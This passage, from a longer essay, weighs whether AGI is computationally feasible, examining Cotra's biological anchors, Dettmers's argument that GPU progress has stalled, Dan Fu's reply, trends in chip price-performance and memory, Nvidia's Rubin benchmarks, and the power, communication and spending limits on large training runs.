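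Cotra also had to guess how much less efficient human designs would be than natural ones. According to a comment by David Schneider-Joseph in *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she settled on about 2.5 orders of magnitude, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they can't describe the AI methods of 2020.

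### The forecast six years later

Cotra's median date for AGI was in the early 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judged that date about 20 years too late. He attributes the error mainly to her estimate of growth in *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data put the figure at 10.7-fold, mostly because algorithms improved faster than she had assumed. Her choice of anchors mattered less. The extreme ones roughly cancel, and a model that keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date as hers.

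Alexander says that the forecast had to cover a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in almost 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in less than 12. He overstates the case when he adds that the choice of horizon hardly matters on this scale. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a year multiplies the computation required by 30 million, which adds seven years even at the faster rate.

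Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, had rejected the approach because the amount of computation a brain uses doesn't bound what other designs need. As Alexander tells it, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did because he thought either present methods would get there quickly or researchers would find better ones before the 2050s. Alexander accepts that reasoning but thinks no new paradigm has arrived.

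*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, sides with Yudkowsky on both points. It counts letting a model compute for longer before answering as the kind of change he had in mind. It also disputes that Alexander should be reassured by the extremes cancelling out. It compares the method to an economist's forecast of national growth whose extremes are the Second Coming and a gift of alien technology. The middle of that range might look sensible, but a prime minister would have good reason to distrust it. The reply argues that the computation done by nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method that includes such a number may include other irrelevant ones.

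The reply accepts rough estimates if their errors are limited. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two usually multiply to an error of about five, which is tolerable, but a single guess with no limit on its error makes the product useless. The estimate based on counting synapses includes such a guess. Biologists can measure how many synapses there are and how often neurons fire, but how much computation to assign to each spike depends on an unconfirmed theory of the neuron.

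This dispute is a problem for the argument that AGI is infeasible, whichever side is right. If estimates of the brain's computation are a fair guide to what AGI needs, the low estimates count as well as the high ones. If Yudkowsky is right that they are no guide, nobody can use them to show that AGI needs more computation than present computers supply.

### What present machines can supply

Nvidia's H100, which draws 700 watts, does up to about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. One chip therefore has the peak speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for a human mind. In 2024 the AI company xAI opened Colossus, a cluster in Memphis with 100,000 H100s and a combined peak of about 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Faster chips and larger clusters have been built since.

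Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and the hardware prices of the time. The table applies the same price per FLOP/s to the other estimates.

| Estimate of what running a mind takes | FLOP/s | H100s at peak speed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | a tenth of one | $1,500 |
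| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | $15,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the synapse count | 10<sup>17</sup> | 100 | $1.5 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual spikes | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | $15 million |
| Dettmers in 2015, dendrites included | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 million | $15 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 billion | $150 trillion |

Real workloads often reach only about a third of a chip's peak speed, which would triple the number of chips needed. Memory is a tighter constraint. At one byte per synapse, a brain's 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. A machine that copied the brain synapse by synapse would fit comfortably in Colossus, but it would need 1,250 to 12,500 chips for storage, even if one chip could do the arithmetic.

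On the first four estimates in the table, present computers are fast enough to run a human mind. Colossus in 2024 had a tenth of the speed that Dettmers's estimate requires. A million H100s at peak speed would meet it, drawing 700 megawatts, not counting cooling, and forecasters expect single campuses to have more power than that by 2030. So even his estimate doesn't show that present chip designs would fail if a company bought enough chips. Only the estimate for simulating the brain's metabolism puts running a mind clearly out of reach, and that figure conflicts with the energy limit unless a machine must do far more computing than the brain does.

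Training is less clear-cut. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025 and 500 times the lifetime anchor. GPT-4's training had already used 20 times the anchor without producing an AGI, so that much computation is not enough with the methods developers have used. If Dettmers is right about the brain, a lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, and the Grok 4 run was 2,000 times too small to match it.

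Someone who accepts one of the other anchors can fairly say that today's machines could not train an AGI by that route. Training the network with a one-second horizon would take 20 times as much computation as training Grok 4. Training the one with a one-year horizon would take about 300 million years on Colossus as it stood in 2024, running at a third of its peak speed. Repeating evolution would take five or six orders of magnitude more computation than that.

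## Whether chips are still getting better

Training an AGI might take 20 times the computing power of today's machines by one estimate, and hundreds of millions of times by another. Better chips would narrow either gap. Krauss assumed that chips would keep improving, but Dettmers argues in a December 2025 post that graphics processors (GPUs), which run most of the world's AI workloads, "will no longer improve meaningfully".

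### The case that they have stopped

An AI chip fetches numbers from memory, does arithmetic on them and stores the results. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient. They help much less with the fetching, because the numbers still have to travel, and Dettmers says the resources needed to move them grow with the square of the distance. (The delay along a plain wire does grow that way, but engineers place amplifiers along long wires, which brings the growth closer to linear.) He points to caches, small memories near the processor's arithmetic circuits. The several levels of cache all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents lie further from those circuits.

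Each new generation of transistors makes memory more expensive relative to arithmetic. Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area, though he gives no measurements. He thinks a company could easily make a chip that does 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, but that the memory could not supply data fast enough to make the extra speed useful.

He dates the peak in performance per dollar to about 2018. Since then, he says, designers have added features that each work only once:

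- 16-bit numbers, and later 8-bit and 4-bit ones
- tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together
- high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor
- a unit that moves blocks of data without tying up the rest of the chip

Dettmers studies how few bits a language model needs, and he thinks chip makers have already adopted the best number formats. He expects new formats to save memory but run slower, or to run faster but use more memory.

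This matters for AI because he believes that linear progress needs exponential resources in every field, from particle physics to software. By this rule, each equal step in a model's performance takes several times as much computation as the step before. He argues that exponential improvement in chips used to offset this growth, so developers got steady progress for steadily rising costs, but that costs now have to rise exponentially. He thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. The only remaining improvements he saw were faster memory, better packaging and better coordination within racks of chips, and he expected the gains from racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

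His account of the past is wrong in one respect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading machines had grown 1.9-fold a year. Developers were already paying exponentially more while their chips improved, so the end of chip progress would worsen an existing problem.

A bigger gap in the argument is that Dettmers never says how much computation AGI needs. He defends the forecast that technology will stall, but a stall rules out AGI only if the technology is still inadequate when it happens. On most of the estimates in the previous section, present machines are already fast enough to run a mind. Dettmers argues by analogy that human brains can't grow any larger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food for two of them, and that digital computers are nearing a similar limit. But the limit on brains depends on how much food one person can digest,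 while a data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts of power.

### How much of each chip goes unused

Within a week, Dan Fu published a reply called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers waste most of their chips' capacity. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20 percent of peak speed, and inference often achieves less than 10 percent.

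If training runs at 20 percent of peak, perfect software could make it at most five times as fast. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, or about six years of progress for chips that double in performance per dollar every 2.5 years. Real programs never reach 100 percent of peak, and reaching 40 percent would only double the speed.

For inference the possible gain looks larger, since going from 5 percent to 100 would be a factor of 20, but most of that shortfall has a physical cause. A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. According to Schreiber, an engineer writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, the speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes and do 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second. To produce a token for one user, it reads each of the model's weights (the numbers set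 in training), which take up two bytes each, and does about two operations with each. That is about one operation per byte, so the chip works at about a third of one percent of its peak.

Serving 300 users together solves much of the data-movement problem that Dettmers describes, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But the chip must still read the stored record of each user's conversation separately, and larger groups make each user wait longer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the trade-off between cheap tokens and fast ones, including limits from memory, networks and delays as well as arithmetic. Data movement therefore accounts for part of the unused capacity that Fu counts, and better kernels can recover only some of that part.

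Fu also proposed training with 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, so moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training could double it. Combined with perfect utilization, this would give a tenfold gain, which matches the order of magnitude that Together AI says is available.

His remaining point was that released models reflect old hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) supports this, reporting that a leading chip remains in use for training frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after its release. Even if chip design had frozen in December 2025, models would have kept benefiting for some time as developers replaced their H100s with chips such as Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025 and offers 2.3 times as much computation per dollar.

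The three gains multiply to a factor of about 23 at the same cost, just enough to cover the gap between the Grok 4 training run and the network with a one-second horizon. That is far short of the factor of 2,000 that separates Grok 4 from a lifetime of learning on Dettmers's estimate of the brain, and further still from Krauss's factor of 10<sup>12</sup>. The gains from better utilization and shorter numbers, like the features on Dettmers's list, can also be made only once. Fu gives good reasons to expect several more years of progress, but after that the chips themselves have to improve.

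### Price, speed and memory since 2018

A fair test of Dettmers's date has to leave out the gains from using shorter numbers. Epoch AI does this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers gets the same score as before.

On that measure, Nvidia's A100 of 2020 delivered 0.65 times as much computation per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. The GB200, which went on sale in late 2024, delivers 1.76 times as much, and the GB300 delivers 2.33. Performance per dollar rose 3.6-fold between the A100 and the GB300, doubling about every 2.7 years. The A100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, so those features can't explain the rise. The measure isn't perfectly neutral, since a designer can raise a chip's score by making 4-bit arithmetic more than proportionally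 fast. But even the GB200 improves on the A100 by a factor of 2.7, so performance per dollar did not peak in 2018.

It rises unevenly. Averaged over all the AI chips that companies bought, it grew only 6 percent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the GB200 and GB300. Someone looking only at the first 18 months could reasonably have concluded that progress was over.

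Other series cover longer periods. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* tracks only speed on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* tracks memory separately.

| What the series measures | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 36% | 2.3 years | Rahman |
| Computation per dollar, GPUs used for AI, to 2023 | 39% | 2.1 years | Epoch AI |
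| Computation per dollar, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Computation per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 34% | 2.4 years | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth, older series | 19% | 4 years | Epoch AI |

The 49 percent comes from only three years of data, and its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent, so it doesn't prove that progress has accelerated. The trade magazine R&D World quotes an estimate of 43 percent a year for 16-bit speed. The figure most favourable to Dettmers is around 20 percent a year, which still doubles speed in under four years. It comes from Epoch AI's announcement of a hardware database and covers only raw operations per second. Epoch AI credited tensor cores and shorter number formats with further gains.

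Dettmers is right that the one-off gains were large. Moving from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones on tensor cores made chips about ten times faster, a gain that would take more than seven years of ordinary progress. He is also right that few such gains remain, since Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits. Developers used to the combined rate of one-off and ordinary gains should expect slower progress. But the evidence supports a slowdown to one doubling every two or three years, and Dettmers's argument holds only if improvement stops.

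The memory figures support him more. At the rates in the table, arithmetic gets about 20 times faster in a decade while memory bandwidth grows less than sixfold, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Bandwidth has grown faster in recent chips, by two to three times per generation according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Latency, the delay before requested data begin to arrive, has not improved. A chip can hide some of that delay by working on other users' requests while it waits, but this doesn't help one user who wants an answer quickly.

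Useful computing capacity grew faster than peak speed in 2026, the opposite of what would happen if Dettmers were right that added arithmetic goes to waste. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports on an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

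### The chips of 2026

Dettmers wrote that the industry had essentially seen its last generation of significant GPU improvements. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is a direct test of that view. The cloud company CoreWeave ran a language model on a pre-production rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and claimed ten times the output per megawatt of a GB200 rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that this claim depended on comparing Rubin with a GB200 running software from 2025.

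At ordinary speeds, up to 100 tokens a second for each user, Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt as a GB300 with up-to-date software. It produced about four times as much at 200 tokens a second and 5.4 times as much at 300, but the last figure is that high only because the GB300 can barely run that fast. Nobody had independently verified CoreWeave's measurements when Ibarra and colleagues wrote, and the model tested was old and few people still used it.

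Rubin also costs more to own and run, at $3.57 per GPU-hour against $1.84 for the GB200. Even so, Ibarra and colleagues found that it produced about 1.5 times as much text per dollar as an up-to-date GB200 at ordinary speeds, and three times as much at 200 tokens a second. The GB200 had been on sale for less than two years, so the smaller gain means that output per dollar doubles roughly every three years, and the larger gain means that it doubles in little more than one. The slower rate is a bit below the long-run trend, but neither rate is close to zero.

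Most of this improvement came from memory. Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the previous generation, while its tensor cores are only twice as fast on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. In an earlier comparison, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, the GB300's 50 percent larger memory allowed a more efficient way of dividing up the work, and its performance per dollar in the middle of the speed range was 2.31 times that of the GB200. Dettmers did expect memory to keep improving, but if faster memory makes the whole system two to four times better, he was wrong to treat it as a minor exception.

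One new feature fits well with his prediction that designers would be left trading speed for memory. Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a small table of values, which shrinks a model with 2.8 trillion weights from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. The chip then multiplies using 8-bit numbers, which is slower than 4-bit arithmetic.

Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a far larger gain, with Rubin producing up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. Rubin's larger and faster memory should help in long sessions like these, but Nvidia made the measurements itself, and IT Brief New Zealand noted that they were still awaiting outside review.

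### How much room silicon has left

Forecasters also expect conventional chips to reach a limit, but later than Dettmers does. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, written when 5-nanometre manufacturing was the state of the art, guessed that progress was more likely to slow than speed up, partly because some analysts expected transistors to cost more in the next manufacturing process. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled what would happen once transistors could shrink no further, and predicted that GPUs of the present kind would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035. The industry's roadmap from the same year projects that transistor gates will stop shrinking around 2028, after which manufacturers would fit in more transistors by stacking them in layers.

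Energy sets another limit. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu added up the energy that a conventional chip must lose to switching transistors, to its wires and to leakage. Their central estimate was that such chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were then. This limit is much tighter than Landauer's and leaves seven to eight doublings. At 2.7 years per doubling, efficiency would keep improving until the early 2040s.

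These doublings would close some of the efficiency gaps cited in the energy argument but not others. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the graphics cards of 2015 needed 11 doublings in efficiency to match it. The H100 provided nearly six, and the remaining five are within the limit. If a brain does 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, those cards needed 21 doublings, and conventional chips would stop about seven short. Krauss's 40 doublings are far beyond the limit, though only a machine restricted to the power a brain uses would need them all.

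### Other kinds of hardware

Most computers keep memory and processor separate and move data between them, an arrangement known as the von Neumann architecture. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 debate with Fu on The MAD Podcast, Dettmers blamed this arrangement for the slowdown. Some digital designs already reduce the data movement. Cerebras, for example, makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer so that more of the data stays on it.

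Analog chips go further and do the arithmetic inside the memory. Each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up. In 2023 IBM researchers described a chip of this kind that did up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt, about nine times the H100's figure for 16-bit numbers. The comparison favors the analog chip, because its operations are less precise. The researchers needed five chips to run a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights, and some current language models are 60,000 times larger.

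Photonic chips compute with light. Lightmatter, an American company, reported in 2025 that its processor could run standard networks for images and text at 65.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second on about 80 watts. That is a little over half the H100's efficiency. Running ordinary networks accurately on a photonic chip was itself an achievement, but the result is not evidence that such chips have already solved the energy problem.

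Reversible computing has the best theoretical prospects, since it could in principle go below the Landauer limit, but it has made the least practical progress. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recovered part of the energy its circuits would normally lose as heat. The chip contained only simple circuits and could not run an AI model.

A forecast of AGI in the next few years shouldn't depend on any of these devices. The claim that AGI will never happen is harder to defend, because it requires all of these devices to fail, along with any design nobody has thought of yet.

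### The predictions against 2026

Dettmers also recalls suggesting in an online thread that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in AI progress. One way to check this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on many tests into a single number. Harder tests are more informative about the strongest models. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gain is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

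Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a score of 154 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. By late 2026 the best model scored 174, according to Globaia, a website that republishes the index. That 20-point gain in about a year is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI measured a steady gain of 14 points a year from September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability.

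Some of the 20 points may come from a change in method, because Epoch AI rebuilt the index's statistical model in November 2026. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune their models to the tests. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index's two top models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real work tasks. Still, the index kept rising, whereas it would have flattened if there had been a plateau.

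The index can't show that better chips caused the rise, because developers also spent more and found better training methods, and either could raise scores without better chips. The index is therefore evidence against the plateau but not against the claim about GPUs. The hardware data are separate evidence against that claim. Dettmers's deadlines for scaling and rack improvements run to the end of 2027, so he could still be right about those.

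Dettmers also names three developments that could quickly reduce the value of the big companies' hardware: advances in research and software, better programs for running freely available models, and a move to other chips. He thinks the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai have already shown that a developer can reach the frontier without enormous resources. He presents this as a commercial risk for companies such as OpenAI, but it also weakens his case against AGI. If researchers can get the same performance from much less computation, the amount that AGI needs is falling too, and chips that have stopped improving may still be good enough.

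## How far computing can grow by adding chips and power

If Dettmers were right and no future chip improved on those already on sale, developers could still get more computation by buying more chips and running them for longer. The computation in a training run is a product of four numbers:

training computation = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × length of the run

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI measured how quickly each number has grown for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, while utilization hardly changed. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6-fold a year. (The total that Epoch AI measured directly grew 4.2-fold. The two differ because developers publish different details for different models.)

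Faster chips therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in training computation. Even if chips had not become faster, more chips and longer training runs would have raised it 2.6-fold a year.

### Why runs will stop getting longer

Part of that growth is about to end. A developer who starts a run mostly commits to the chips and methods of that day, and a rival who starts later gets better ones. Suppose technology improves by a factor of g each year. Among runs that finish on the same date, one that lasts d years achieves an amount proportional to d × g<sup>−d</sup>, because extra time helps but older technology hurts. This is greatest when

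d = 1 / ln g.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold. Multiplying the two gives g of about 4.05, which makes the best length for a training run 8.6 months. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and at that rate they will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029.

The nine-month limit on training runs applies only while technology is improving. If chips and methods stopped improving, nobody would gain by waiting to start a run, and a developer could train one model on the same machines for years. So anyone who argues that AGI is infeasible because technology has stalled can't also assume that runs stop at nine months.

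As long as progress continues, further growth in computing will have to come from the machines. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the number of chips in the leading clusters and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. The leading machine in 2019, the US government's Summit, needed 13 megawatts. By March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips, needed 300 megawatts and had cost about $7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could repeat the two-week training run that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in under two hours.

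### What limits a single run

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
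| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Text, images and other data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays in communication | does not depend on supply | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

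These ranges are the basis for the run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP that Shah and colleagues cite as feasible. Epoch AI did not try to predict whether anyone would pay for it.

Epoch AI expected **power** to limit growth first. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling, networking and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP takes 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

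Without chips better than the H100, the run would lose the factor of four that they provide, but not the gain from 8-bit numbers, which H100s can already use. It would need about 24 gigawatts and 14 million H100s, which would cost more than $400 billion at Epoch AI's price of $30,000 each. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the best-supplied American company could gather about 8 gigawatts for one run by 2030. The run would need three times that much, which is still within Epoch AI's range and is 2 percent of US generating capacity. Freezing chip design at the H100 would make the run far harder to power and pay for, and would probably delay it past 2030, but would not rule it out.

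The wait for power equipment is a bigger obstacle than its cost, because some of it takes years to arrive. By 2030 the equipment to power a run would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips, so a developer who can afford the chips could probably afford the equipment too.

| What a developer may need | Typical wait in the United States |
|---|---|
| A gas plant or solar farm | under 2 years |
| Transformers | up to 2 years |
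| A grid connection for a new power source | 5 years |
| A power station of more than 3 gigawatts | about 5 years |
| A transmission line | about 10 years |

Developers can avoid some of these waits by generating power on site or by spreading a training run across multiple data centres, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that spreading runs out will become more common. It extrapolates to a machine in 2030 that draws 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and reports that no known industrial site uses several gigawatts.

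In 2024, production of AI chips was limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and by *packaging*, the step that joins stacks of that memory to the processor. Epoch AI calculated that the 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5 percent of the capacity of the process that makes their processors. Memory makers, however, had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a March 2026 finding that memory and packaging were again the bottlenecks in 2025.

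Manufacturers can relieve both shortages. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to expand it by 60 percent a year through 2026. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, which would still leave buyers waiting. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That was 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, and because the newer chips were also faster, the total computing capacity of its shipments doubled.

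**Communication** time also limits the size of a training run. The chips process a batch of data in parallel, combine the results and update the model's weights before starting the next batch. Because the updates have to happen in order, the time each one takes limits how many fit in a run. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which data centres across the United States share a fibre loop 11,000 kilometres long. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round, and each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run can fit about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model trains on about 10<sup>16</sup> tokens. Training a model sized to match that much data takes 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

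The limit set by distance is 300 times the run Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030, so distance alone won't stop developers. The volume of data they must move is a tighter constraint. Using a single network switch at each site, of the best kind sold in 2024, would limit the run to 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, though developers can install many switches. Erdil (2024) estimated that moving data becomes a problem at 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP and that training reaches a "latency wall" at 2 × 10<sup>31</sup>. Larger batches might raise both limits, if models still learn well from them.

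Spending more on the same equipment can ease shortages of power and memory, but it does not raise this limit. Cotra's brain-sized network with a one-year horizon would need a training run about 10,000 times larger than the limit allows, so on that anchor more chips would not be enough.

### What companies have built since

The build-out has run ahead of the trend from early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolated to a leading machine in June 2026 with the capacity of 500,000 H100s, drawing 600 megawatts and costing $14 billion. By that spring, according to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the capacity of about 700,000 H100s. It drew 1.1 gigawatts and had cost $35 billion. xAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, about the level extrapolated for June 2027. (The comparison is rough, since the extrapolation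 counts speed on 16-bit numbers and the later figures count speed on 8-bit ones.)

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. If Meta keeps to that schedule, the record will have grown about threefold a year since the first Colossus, despite almost no growth in the year after July 2026.

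At 40 percent of peak speed, Colossus 2 could do about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in a nine-month training run using 16-bit arithmetic, enough for Cotra's network with a one-second horizon. Hyperion could do about 3.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> under the same conditions. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double both figures, leaving Hyperion at about a third of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>. These figures assume that the owner devotes the whole site to one model, but owners often have other uses for it.

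*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported that the AI chips already sold worldwide needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI later estimated that sales through the end of 2025 came to 20.2 million H100-equivalents. In 2024, it had calculated that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need almost 20 million.

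So by the end of 2025 the world already had enough chips for such a run, but nobody could have gathered them all. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, and estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. The obstacle was that the chips had different owners and competing uses, which does not prove that present designs could never supply the computation.

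### How long a 400-fold increase takes

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be about 400 times larger. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growing 400-fold would take 3.7 years at that rate, or 8.6 years if computation only doubled each year. The last column of the table shows a more pessimistic case, in which chips stop improving, runs stop getting longer, and only the number of chips grows, at its past rate of 1.69-fold a year.

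| Size of run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years at 5-fold | Years at 2-fold | Years with more chips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>28</sup> (brain-sized network, one-second horizon) | 20 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> (Epoch AI's estimate for 2030) | 400 | 3.7 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| 10<sup>30</sup> (a lifetime of learning, on Dettmers's estimate of the brain) | 2,000 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 14.5 |

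Counting from mid-2025, when xAI released Grok 4, the 400-fold increase arrives in early 2029 at the fast rate, in early 2034 at the slow one, and in late 2036 with more chips alone. An argument that AGI needs 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP and therefore will not exist by 2030 could be correct in the last two cases, but the same argument about 2040 fails in all three.

It is hard to tell whether fivefold growth has continued. In spring 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though a run three times as large would have been on trend by then. Growth may have slowed, or developers may no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs.

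### When spending can no longer multiply

Most of the growth in computing has come from spending more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Four more years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to $10 trillion, roughly a third of US economic output. That won't happen unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

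The philosopher Toby Ord, among others, argues that growth in computing must slow once spending can no longer multiply. Chips would still get cheaper, but at the rates in the previous section, that would add only 35 to 50 percent more computing a year.

There are already signs of financial strain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than they take in have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, which makes them more dependent on investors' expectations of future returns.

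Developers could also take a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a while. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, barely faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which grows 2.3-fold. If three companies already use 20 to 30 percent of all AI computing, taking the rest would give them a one-time, three- to fivefold increase in supply.

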